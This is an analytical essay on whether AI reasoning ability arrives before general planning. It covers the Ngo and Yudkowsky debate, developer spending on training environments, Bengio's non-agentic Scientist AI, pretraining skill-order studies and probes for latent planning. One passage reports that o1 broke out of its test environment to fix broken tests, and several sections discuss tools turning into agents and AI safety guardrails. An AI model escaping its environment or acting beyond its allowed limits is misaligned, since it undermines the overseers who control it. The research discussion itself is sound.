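Ngo did not see a sharp boundary between isolated and entangled problems. Some physics is barely separable from mathematics, while a person moving around in the world is at the other extreme. He thought an AI could have a limited ability to reason about its effects on the world, which might be enough for experiments but not for running a company.

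Yudkowsky replied that how much of an ability an AI has matters less than the machinery it needs to have any. Asking people in the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine, for example, would not be much different from asking them for a hundred. This seems right for some abilities. An AI that can compare the likely results of two experiments may have most of what it needs to compare two business strategies. The argument seems less right for memory and reliability, since working for a day is easier than working for a month.

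They did roughly agree on how to recognise shallow understanding. If an AI has only memorised patterns for affecting the world, it should fail on examples slightly outside its training data.

Yudkowsky never fully explained why he thought designing nanomachinery would require planning. He said that publishing a correct list of what GPT-like systems lacked would not benefit the world, and that he had repeatedly failed to teach people the more abstract idea behind his view. Both reasons are understandable, but without a fuller explanation, other people can't check an important part of his argument.

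He also said he could not have predicted that AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system with nothing like general intelligence, would solve protein folding. By his account, some people in 2008 had questioned his claim that superintelligences would be able to solve it. He granted that if designing nanomachines took the same kind of thinking, people might be able to do it safely with a successor to AlphaFold. He didn't expect this, but he listed among the more plausible "miracles" a narrow AI that designs nanomachines without ever learning enough to understand the wider world.

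*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay whose author shares Yudkowsky's pessimism but does not speak for him, makes a much sharper distinction. It claims that a system either has general intelligence or does not, just as a computer either is or isn't *Turing-complete* (able in principle to run any computation). On this view, pursuing goals is part of general intelligence because every step of general reasoning aims at some outcome, though the outcome can change from moment to moment.

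The essay classifies language models as systems without general intelligence. If someone tells a model that a nonsense word stands for −1 and asks it to add 3, the model can answer because it already has a method for handling variables. The essay claims that models do everything this way, by fitting new information into methods they learned in training, and that they can't develop new methods. It concludes that such systems won't produce useful research.

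That conclusion looks wrong now that a Claude model has found the core of a new 3-SAT algorithm with no human input. Either the model has general intelligence or important research doesn't require it. The essay allows for the first possibility, since general intelligence could start out weak and might go unnoticed, but this makes its claim very hard to test. The comparison with Turing-completeness is also of limited help. Two computers can both be Turing-complete while one is a billion times faster, so a sharp difference in principle may still appear as gradual progress in practice.

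If the essay is right about the sharp difference, the gap could close very quickly. Language models have become highly capable with little training in pursuing goals, so the essay warns that the first method to instil general intelligence might take a model from having none to a superhuman level within a few steps of a single training run.

Soares's later restatement, *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, is more moderate. He says that an AI can be partly goal-oriented, and that the more its success depends on making long-term plans and revising them when something unexpected happens, the more consistently it will steer towards particular outcomes. This is easier to defend than an all-or-nothing claim, but it allows for a period in which AIs are excellent at mathematics and at short, well-defined pieces of science. The length of that period would depend partly on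 how much useful work people can divide into pieces that need little replanning. In 2021 Yudkowsky guessed that the world would spend less than five years with AIs of roughly human generality before someone could scale one up to a catastrophic level, though he held this less firmly than some of his other predictions.

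## The case that developers choose the order

The third view is that a model becomes good at whatever its developer supplies data and rewards for. Abilities therefore have no natural order of the kind Ngo and Yudkowsky both tried to work out from the abilities themselves. On this view, if reasoning arrives before planning, that is because developers trained for reasoning first. A company that spent the same money in a different order might get a model that ran projects competently but was poor at proofs.

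### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately.

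Reasoning could appear before planning even if both depend on the same underlying ability. If hard proofs need less of that ability than long projects do, proofs will come first for every developer. Companies could change the speed but not the order, and none could keep improving a model's reasoning for long while its planning stayed poor. If the order instead depends on what developers fund, the gap will last as long as they decline to pay for planning, and planning could also come first.

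Ordinary benchmark scores would look much the same whether abilities share an underlying cause or developers choose which ones to build. A shared cause would make the scores rise together. They would also rise together if developers paid for many abilities at once because customers want models that can do many things.

The history of AI contains examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, whereas early language models were trained only to predict web text but beat specialised programs at many language tasks. Epoch AI leaned slightly towards the contingent world, partly because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. This is nearly the reverse of the order Ngo expected. Claude models have since become very good at mathematics, but this fits either world, since Anthropic may have invested in mathematics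 specifically or the improvement may have come from a general rise in ability.

A more direct comparison, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found that progress sped up on three of four measures at about the time reasoning models appeared: a general index, a mathematics index and METR's time horizon. The trend for reasoning models was roughly two to three times as steep as for earlier ones. The fourth measure, from WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Developers had trained models heavily for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but not for WeirdML's unusual conditions.

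This is what we would expect in the contingent world. But the WeirdML data covers only about a year before reasoning models, so a change in its trend would have been hard to detect. Mathematics and time horizons also sped up together, which we would expect in a deep world too. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, though, so developers may have trained for both.

### What the laboratories buy

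Spending is better evidence of what developers think they have to pay for. Much of it now goes on reinforcement learning environments, simulated workplaces where models can practise tasks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained o1, its first reasoning model, on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, and laboratories then widened the range of tasks. Epoch AI also cites a report in The Information that by September 2025 Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year.

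Some of these purchases are very specific. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* counts more than 35 companies that sell environments. Some build copies of websites such as DoorDash, a food delivery service, for models to practise on. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds to train ChatGPT Agent. Palazzolo reported in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that laboratories also pay for imitations of Salesforce and Excel.

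Developers also buy human judgement one profession at a time. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters offering lawyers $400 an hour to teach and grade models. According to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026), Mercor, which supplies such experts, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from AI model developers. In July, Mercor bought a company that designs environments.

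Developers pay for training environments that copy software such as Salesforce, which suggests that skill at proofs doesn't reliably turn into skill at using that software. But the purchases don't rule out a deep world, as Epoch AI points out, because practice in a few hundred environments might also improve a model in thousands it has never seen. Developers are in a position to know whether it does. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data trade from 虎嗅网, says that buyers have started to calculate the return on each purchase and to run ablations, comparing models trained with and without a dataset. If buyers also published how much each dataset improved *unrelated* skills, outsiders could learn a lot about whether this is a deep world.

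Developers may not choose the order freely, because some skills cost more to train and take longer. A proof checker can mark millions of attempts for little more than the cost of the computing. A copied website costs thousands of dollars, and Huxiu puts a single complete recording of somebody doing a job at about 10,000 yuan. Feedback on a year of running a company takes a year, as Ngo noted. Every developer faces roughly the same prices and delays, and so has the same reason to train for mathematics first. Even if the order depends on developers' choices, then, reasoning might usually come before planning, though a developer willing to pay more could change that.

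### A reasoner designed not to plan

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants developers to separate the two abilities on purpose. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), he distinguishes reasoning training, which rewards correct answers to checkable problems, from agentic training, which rewards completing tasks in the outside world. He blames agents' recent misbehaviour on the path companies have chosen and says the outcome "is not inevitable".

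*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative called *Scientist AI*, which would explain the world without trying to change it. Its world model would generate theories that could explain the available data, and its inference machine would use them to compute conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a drug shrinks a tumour given everything known so far. To choose an experiment, researchers could ask the AI how likely each result would be under each theory. They, or ordinary code, would then pick the experiment that best distinguishes the theories. Yudkowsky expected this kind of work to require planning, but here the AI would only supply the probabilities.

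*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains in more detail how the central component, called the Predictor, is supposed to remain without goals. Today's models learn by imitating text that people wrote in pursuit of their own goals. The Predictor would instead learn from text that software has relabelled, so that "red is the best colour" becomes "this person said that red is the best colour". It would then learn to explain the statement rather than imitate it.

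The other safeguard, *consequence-invariance*, requires that training never favour one version of the Predictor over another because of what its answers bring about. The data stay fixed during a training run, and developers can't choose between checkpoints based on what happened after deployment. The Predictor may still forecast the consequences of its own answers, but it gets no reward for causing them. Separate code, which people can inspect, handles anything that requires action. This code also withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the probability of a specified harm too much.

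The paper's main result is a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to how well they do on the training objective. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous ones in any band before training, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Then

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

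If one Predictor in a trillion is dangerous and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a billion.

The algebra is simple, so the argument depends nearly entirely on whether $C$ and $R$ are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm would require it to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If each error has a 1% chance and the errors are independent, the chance of all 10,000 is $10^{-20{,}000}$. But errors in a neural network are often not independent, and one mistaken idea about what harms people could cause thousands of them. Bengio and colleagues offer the figure only as an illustration, and their proof does not assume independence. They also acknowledge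 that nobody can directly compute $C$ or $R$ in practice, and that experiments could refute the claim that $R$ is small but could not establish it on their own.

By late 2026 LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, had produced a safety proof that depends on untested assumptions. The paper gives requirements for the relabelling software but no finished algorithm, and leaves experiments to future work. LawZero has also published experiments in which existing language models detected noise that researchers had added to their activations, but these do not test the new design. Canada and Germany have committed up to C$300 million (Soltys, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*), less than a third of what Anthropic discussed spending on environments in one year. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans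 to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that checks other AIs' actions. Until then, it is unclear whether this kind of training can produce a scientist as capable as the models it would compete with.

Even a successful Scientist AI might not remain only a predictor for long. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to achieve a goal and feeding back the results. This is the external switch Yudkowsky described. The system might even recommend the change, because, as *Tools want to become agents* points out, when someone asks an AI for the best plan, the most useful resource for carrying it out may be the AI itself. If developers choose the order, they can create a gap between narrow reasoning and general planning, but maintaining it may depend on everyone who has access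 to the system.

### Do agents beat tools?

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such a gap would be unstable. Gwern thinks agents will be more intelligent and more commercially successful than tool AIs, which only answer questions and leave the actions to people.

The economic argument is that people slow things down. If human approval takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a person and a computer play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, teams were increasingly winning because the human on the opposing team had made a mistake. Customers also mostly want results. For example, someone who asks for directions would usually prefer just to arrive.

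Gwern also argues that being able to choose actions can make an AI more intelligent, because it can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which experiment to run. For example, a medical trial that is adjusted as results come in can often finish with a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need. An agent can also choose not to act when acting doesn't help, so in principle it should do at least as well as a tool at any task.

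That last step shows only that a good enough agent *could* match a tool, not that the same training budget would produce such an agent. Most of the training of a language model such as Olmo 3 still consists of predicting fixed text. Many of Gwern's examples also involve very limited choices, such as which part of an input to focus on. A trial can stop early by following a simple statistical rule, without anything like general planning.

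Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can search databases, run code and gather information while the Predictor stays free of goals. Outside code makes the requests, and the Predictor receives the results only as further evidence for the current question. If the system learns which requests to make, it should count a request as successful when it improves the prediction, not when it changes the world. This would recover many of the benefits Gwern describes. It is less clear that it would work for a months-long research project, and the paper leaves the design of such an agent to later work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the organisation is now researching agentic extensions.

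The economic argument is harder to answer, and Bengio and colleagues largely accept it. They wrote in 2025 that competition between companies and between countries selects for more agentic AI, and that the only solution is global coordination. They added that coordination might be easier if people could get many of AI's benefits from safer systems. Starting with a guardrail also makes commercial sense, because the more agents companies use, the more they need something to check those agents.

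Gwern's economic case is compatible with the third view because it is a prediction about what developers will choose. Developers will invest in planning as soon as customers will pay for it, and the market for copied websites suggests that customers already do. Deliberately delaying planning could also be risky. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that progress in tools builds up planning ability that later agents can use, so a long period of tools could end with a more sudden jump.

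### What would count against this view

If every company's models learned to prove theorems before they learned to run projects, that alone would be only weak evidence against the third view, because the companies face similar costs and many use the same suppliers. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes report summarised in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

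Finding the same order under very different training would be much more telling. A developer could train two copies of one base model with the same amount of compute, the first on proofs and then on long projects, the second in the reverse order. If the second copy made little progress on projects until it had learned proofs, reasoning would look like a prerequisite for planning. If each copy first became good at whatever it practised first, the third view would gain a lot of support.

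Skills that developers didn't train for would also count against this view. Epoch AI suggests finding a test of something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow general ability. This is difficult for outsiders, who don't know what a model saw in training. o1 may be another example. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, it broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The essay argues that AIs become more driven as they become more effective, whether or not developers want this. But fixing broken software is close to the coding that o1 had practised, so the incident is only weak evidence that planning develops from reasoning without separate training.

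Simple skills appear in a fairly stable order during pretraining, which counts against the view that developers determine the order of all abilities. Developers may still determine the order of complex abilities such as proving theorems and running projects.

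## The order in which skills appear during pretraining

The evidence that models learn simple skills in a stable order comes from testing checkpoints saved during training. A 2021 study of RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, found that it learned grammar and facts at different rates. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide the most thorough recent evidence in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* They gave 91 small tests to checkpoints of open models from four families. They were testing their *implicit curriculum hypothesis*, which holds that skills appear in much the same order in every model, and that a skill built out of others appears after its parts.

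Liu and colleagues used 53 simple tasks, which each involve roughly one operation, and 38 composite tasks, which chain several together. They tested models with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 checkpoints of each model over the first trillion tokens of pretraining. That is about one checkpoint every 50 billion tokens, though they give the interval as 20 billion, which doesn't fit. Training for the Pythia models stops at 300 billion tokens. Each prompt contained a few solved examples and a new problem, and only an exactly correct answer counted. In the main results, the threshold for emergence was 80% accuracy.

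The tasks emerged in roughly this order:

| Skill | Example |
|---|---|
| Copying | gTpigTHK → gTpigTHK |
| Simple string operations | b → B |
| Finding facts in a passage, working out who a pronoun refers to | "Alice told Bob that she would be late." Who is "she"? → Alice |
| Logic and simple world knowledge | Afghanistan → Kabul |
| Multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning | Start with 10, subtract 3, multiply by 4 → 28 |

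Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks by emergence time in each model, then calculated the correlation between the rankings for each pair of models. The correlation is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Across 45 pairs, the mean was 0.81 and the values ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The paper lists nine models, which would make only 36 pairs. The other nine pairs involve a tenth model, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, which is in the table of correlations but not in the list of models. Leaving it out raises the mean only to 0.82.

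Amber and Crystal, two 7-billion-parameter models from the LLM360 project, are the most useful pair for judging whether developers determine the order in which skills appear. Amber learned mainly from ordinary language and Crystal from a mixture with much more code, yet the orders in which they acquired skills correlate at 0.87. This shows that the order stays similar across the usual differences between developers' training recipes. It doesn't show whether a deliberate attempt could change the order, because both models learned to predict human-written text and nobody tried to make either learn arithmetic before copying.

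### Parts before wholes

One composite task is to turn "run" into "RUNNING". It combines two simple tasks, changing a verb to its "-ing" form and changing lowercase letters to capitals. If a model passes the threshold for capitals after 100 billion tokens and for "-ing" forms after 200 billion, the hypothesis predicts that it will pass the threshold for "RUNNING" at 200 billion tokens or later. Liu and colleagues call it a weak inversion if the model learns the composite task before one of the simple tasks, for example at 150 billion tokens, and a strong inversion if it learns the composite task before both, for example at 50 billion.

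In 54 of 76 cases (71%), the composite emerged no earlier than its parts. The other 22 cases were inversions, 19 weak and three strong. Liu and colleagues don't explain why there are 76 cases when the suite has 38 composites.

This count somewhat favours the hypothesis. If a composite and its parts all pass between the same two checkpoints, the tie counts as support, and ties are likely when checkpoints are so far apart. Composites would also tend to pass later even if learning one skill did nothing to help a model learn another, because the model has to get every step right. A model that gets each of two steps right 80% of the time, with independent errors, will get both right only 64% of the time. It needs about 89% on each step to reach 80% on the whole.

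The inversions may be due more to the tests than to the models. All three strong inversions involve finding a first letter. The example for the simple task is a whole sentence ("the cat went up the tree"), whereas the composite tasks require the first letter of a single word, which may be easier. A skill that researchers test separately isn't always the one the model uses in a composite task.

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict how a model's accuracy on a composite task would change during training without using its scores on that task. For each task, they averaged the model's internal activations just before it gave a correct answer. They then predicted the composite task's learning curve from those of other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar activations. Over 26 composites, the predicted curves explained 68% to 84% of the variation in the real ones, depending on the model.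 One of the best predictions was for translating a French word into English capitals (99%), and one of the weaker was for the same task in the other direction (51%).

These percentages measure how well the method predicts the shape of a curve, and a prediction can have the right shape but be too high or too low throughout. When Liu and colleagues used only simple tasks to make the predictions, the average error in accuracy grew by about 13 percentage points, so composite tasks have something in common that can't be inferred from their parts. The method also needs prompts that the model has answered correctly, so it can help reconstruct when a model learned something, but it can't predict an ability that no checkpoint has yet.

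### Why simple skills might come first

Neural networks tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, which is known as *simplicity bias*. Language models, for example, learn which word usually follows another before they learn patterns that depend on several earlier words. But as Liu and colleagues point out, researchers often leave "simple" vague, and there is no agreed way to calculate whether a proof is simpler than a plan.

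A more precise idea is the *quanta hypothesis*, which Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed to explain why a model's average error falls smoothly while particular abilities can appear suddenly. They suppose that predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, and that a model either has each one or doesn't. The most useful skills come first. If the $k$-th most useful skill is needed for a share $p_k$ of predictions, they assume

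$$p_k = \frac{1}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,k^{-(\alpha+1)},$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that controls how quickly usefulness falls off, and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is a constant that makes the shares add up to one. Suppose that learning a skill lowers the error on the predictions that need it from $b$ to $a$. A model with the first $n$ skills then has an average error of

$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

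This curve is smooth even though it is the sum of many small jumps. If the training needed for a skill is inversely proportional to how often the skill comes up, the $k$-th skill takes $k^{\alpha+1}$ times as long to learn as the first. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the tenth skill takes about 25 times as long.

Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network receives a string of 100 ones and zeros and predicts whether three particular positions contain an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks came up much more often than others. The network learned each one suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while its average error fell smoothly. But in the Pythia models, which were trained on real text, predictions of most words improved gradually across several model sizes, and only some improved in a single jump.

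Under the hypothesis, the order depends on the training text, which developers choose. The web has plenty of finished plans but probably few complete records of people carrying out long projects, including their mistakes and changes of plan. If so, models would learn to write plans long before they learned to manage projects, but a developer could narrow the gap by adding such records. Repeating the same text wouldn't help much. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which uses the quanta hypothesis to work out how models improve when data is scarce, assumes that repeated passes do not create new rare skills.

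Some skills depend on others, although the original hypothesis treats them as independent. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) studied this by adding a composite task to the odd-or-even problem. Each of four simple subtasks involved four positions out of 64, and the composite involved all 16 of those positions. When the training data contained all five tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite within two billion examples, most of them within 200 million. When the data contained only the composite, none of the 40 learned it. A network that has learned the subtasks only has to combine their answers, whereas one that hasn't must find the right 16 positions all at once.

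If hard reasoning and general planning are related in this way, developers can't expect to get the harder one with little compute by training for it alone. The experiment also helps explain why the best mathematical AIs know so much about other subjects, since a narrow skill can require broad training. But Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and note that companies can train self-driving cars without a broad collection of text. The experiment also doesn't show whether proving theorems is a component of planning projects, planning projects is a component of proving theorems, or both depend on something simpler.

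*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) offers another account, the *Domino model*, in which models learn skills one after another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) explains that this can happen because some tasks are much more common than others or because one skill is built from another. In the Domino model, the time needed to learn $n$ skills grows in proportion to $n$, so late skills arrive sooner than the quanta hypothesis predicts. This seems to fit published data on training time better, though *Physics of Skill Learning* doesn't claim that the model fully describes how AI models improve. Frequency and dependency probably both matter. The distinction is important for the gap between reasoning and planning because developers can change how often a task appears in the data but not which skills it requires.

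### When has a model learned something?

The stable order depends on measuring every model against the same fixed standard. Liu and colleagues also tried a *relative* threshold, which a model passes when it reaches a given fraction of its own best score on a task. The agreement between models was much weaker:

| Threshold | Mean correlation | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 |
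| Fixed, 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Relative, half of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Relative, 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 |

Liu and colleagues think the relative thresholds are misleading. If a weak model's best arithmetic score is 10%, it passes a threshold of half its best score at 5%, when it still can't do arithmetic. A fixed threshold marks when a skill starts to work, and they suggest that models share the order in which skills reach that point.

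That is reasonable, but fixed thresholds can also make the agreement look stronger than it is. Liu and colleagues put every task that a model never learned in joint last place. If two models fail the same 30 tasks, the correlation between them rises regardless of when they learned the others. Part of the stable order may therefore reflect only that the same tasks are hard for every model. That would still help in judging which abilities need a bigger model, but it is weaker evidence about the order in which skills appear within a training run.

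A model can also lose what it has learned. *LensLapse* (2026), a tool for seeing which word each layer of a model ranks highest, tracked the answer "Tokyo" through 38 checkpoints. It ranked highest at only ten of them, dropped out for most of the period between steps 12,000 and 56,000, and later recovered. Bigger models didn't always learn it sooner. It appeared at step 72,000 in a model with 14 million parameters, step 8,000 with 70 million and step 32,000 with 160 million. The first checkpoint past a threshold may therefore be a fluke, which is a good reason to require three in a row. That stricter rule still gives a mean correlation of 0.79, so flukes can't account for most of the agreement.

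Researchers have disputed for longer whether abilities appear suddenly at all. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described *emergent abilities*, which large models have and smaller ones lack, and which nobody could have predicted by extending the trend from smaller models. As ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026) explains, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that the jumps result from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time will score 11%, one that does so 90% of the time will score 35%, and one that does so 99% of the time will score 90%. The score rises sharply even though the underlying skill improves steadily. A measure that gives credit for each correct token shows no jump.

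This is a strong objection to many reported jumps, and Shulman's point about long chains of work implies that it applies to agentic tests too. It also affects the emergence times that Liu and colleagues report, because they accept only exact answers. But answer length can't explain the whole order. Copying eight random letters requires a longer answer than most of the arithmetic problems, yet models learn it first.

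Later work has found some jumps that don't seem to come from the scoring. In the odd-or-even problem, the sudden drops are in the error that training minimises, which is a smooth measure. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how models reason in several steps, reports that a number of studies have found multi-step reasoning appearing abruptly. In one, models trained from scratch on symbolic problems first memorised the answers and only later learned a general method. The change inside a model may be more gradual. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that useful internal features build up while performance is still poor, before the model suddenly masters the whole task. Someone who watches only the scores may therefore have little warning.

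Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argued in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that nobody can refute the claim that new abilities emerge unexpectedly, because it doesn't specify which abilities or when. The implicit curriculum hypothesis is easier to refute because it predicts an order. If a new model learned three-step arithmetic before copying, that would count against the hypothesis. *Logic Before Language* (2026), a study of models that train on formal derivations before ordinary text, treats the order as broadly consistent across model families, data mixtures and random starting points, but it cites Liu and colleagues' result for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

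### How-to procedures as a proxy for planning

None of the 91 tasks tests general planning. The hardest involve a few steps of arithmetic or logic, and the model never has to act, see what happens and revise its approach. Liu and colleagues also stop at a trillion tokens, when some abilities can still improve a lot. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a model designed for mathematics and web search, reports scores from 54 checkpoints up to 4.19 trillion tokens. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the model went from 25% (about what guessing would give) to 56% at one trillion tokens and 76% at the end. With a threshold of 70%, that ability emerges only at around 2.5 trillion. But on WinoGrande, which tests the use of common sense to work out what a word refers to, the model reached 66% by one trillion tokens and was still at 66% at 2.5 trillion.

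How2Bench, from *How2Everything*, is the closest thing to a planning test with scores throughout training. The model receives a goal and a list of resources, and writes a procedure with a specified number of steps. A second model compares this with a procedure from the web and looks for any mistake that would stop a person from achieving the goal. In one example, a model explains how to sell a share of a jointly owned flat but leaves out the 30 days that the other owners have to respond. The score is the percentage of procedures with no such mistake.

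| Model | First checkpoint | End of pretraining | After mid-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.09 | 10.43 | 22.29 | 27.36 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 1.79 | 17.74 | 35.50 | 40.56 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 4.13 | 21.59 | 24.91 | 30.23 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 6.21 | 31.00 | 38.31 | 43.16 |

The models learned what a procedure looks like well before they learned to write a good one. Between training steps 9,000 and 46,000, the smaller OLMo 2 model went from writing 38% of its procedures with the wrong number of steps to 7%. That share didn't improve consistently afterward, but the model's How2Bench score kept rising.

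The training recipe greatly affected when skills appeared. The smaller OLMo 2 model gained more from mid-training than from all of pretraining, while the Olmo 3 model of the same size gained most of its ability in pretraining and only about three points in mid-training. A tenth of the way through pretraining, after roughly 600 billion tokens, the Olmo 3 model scored 16.00, a score the OLMo 2 model had not reached after 3.9 trillion. So even if simple skills appear in a stable order, a more complicated skill can appear at very different points in training in two generations of the same model family.

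*How2Everything* also reports the results of using the same reinforcement learning to improve procedures from different pretraining checkpoints of the smaller Olmo 3 model. It raised the score of a checkpoint from a tenth of the way through pretraining by 3.6 points, and that of the final checkpoint by 20.3 points. This suggests that developers can't get planning early just by rewarding it early, because the rewards work much better once the model has learned a lot from text.

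Three models that had already been through post-training gained 10 to 13 points on How2Bench from the same kind of reinforcement learning. Their average scores on twelve other tests, including mathematics and programming, rose by about one point at most. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, one model's score stayed the same, one fell by two points and one rose by three. Developers can therefore improve a model's written procedures without improving its mathematics much, which fits the view that they have to work on each ability separately. The more important question for the gap is whether training only on mathematics would also improve the procedures, which this experiment didn't test.

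How2Bench leaves out most of what makes planning difficult. Nobody carries out the procedures, so nothing unexpected happens and the model never has to revise anything. The model also doesn't have to find out what resources it needs or decide how many steps to take. The benchmark includes only procedures with 5 to 15 steps, and it excludes pure calculations and anything that involves operating a website or an app. The automated judge agrees with the majority of human judges only about 80% of the time and tends to score longer answers higher.

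Even within these limits, longer procedures are harder. Across seven models, each extra step lowered the odds of a faultless procedure by about 20%, after adjusting for topic, resources and the length of the answer. If that continued, ten more steps would cut the odds to about a ninth of their original value, though some of the effect comes from having more places to make a mistake. A project that takes months has far more than 15 steps, but it also gives the planner chances to notice and fix mistakes, so How2Bench can't show how quickly success would fall. A written procedure also can't show whether the model had already planned a later step when it wrote an earlier one.

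## When planning appears inside a model

A model writes one token at a time, but it may already have chosen a later word when it writes an earlier one. Researchers look for evidence of this in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The simplest tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict something from those activations. If a probe can predict a later word from the activations at an earlier position, that alone doesn't show that the model planned the word.

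Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that being able to predict a model's later output with a probe isn't enough to show that the model plans. A model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 doesn't need to plan, yet a probe could easily predict what it will write several steps later. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar point about stories, where information about a later event may be in the activations only because it helps the model produce the current word.

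Hanna and Ameisen tested this by asking models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. In some models, a probe could predict the animal fairly well from the activations at the end of the prompt. But when they replaced those activations with ones from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the story switched to that animal less than 10% of the time. The words before the animal weren't specific to it either, since "small, curious" could describe a fox or almost any other creature. These results don't rule out planning, because the models may have stored the choice in several places, but they show that a successful probe is weak evidence of planning.

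Hanna and Ameisen therefore count something as latent planning only if a representation inside the model meets two conditions:

- *Forward planning*: the representation causes the model to produce a particular word or concept later than the next token.
- *Backward planning*: the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that suit the later one.

A model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may represent Austin before it writes "is". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin", the first condition holds. The second condition still fails, because the model would have written "is" whatever the capital was.

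### How a model gets to "an accountant"

The main test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only because "accountant" comes after it. "A" is far more common than "an", so a model that doesn't look ahead will usually write "a". Hanna and Ameisen had a Claude model write 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which call for "an". They checked the descriptions by hand, rewrote some, and gave them to Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models.

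All the models did well on the "a" cases. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, never wrote "an". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models sometimes did, and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

To see how it did this, the researchers used *transcoders*. A transcoder is a second network that learns to reproduce the output of one part of the model using a very large set of features, of which only a few are active at once. Ideally each feature stands for one concept, so a person can label it by looking at the texts that activate it most. The researchers can then trace which features activate which others. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the steps are roughly these:

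1. The description activates features for accountants and accounting.
2. Those features activate others that make the word "accountant", or its first piece "acc", more likely.
3. These in turn activate features that favour "an" over "a".
4. The model writes "an", and then "accountant".

The researchers checked this by changing the features. When they set the accountant-type features to zero in cases a model had got right, "an" became less likely. When they multiplied the features by five in cases a model had got wrong, "an" became much more likely. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. Neither change had much effect where the right answer was "a", presumably because a model doesn't need a plan to write the word it would write anyway.

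Two other explanations don't involve planning. First, the accountant features might raise the probability of "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. But when the researchers boosted those features and froze all the others, the effect mostly disappeared, so much of it passes through the features in the third step. Second, the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word. That is harder to rule out with this task, which is one reason to look at a second task.

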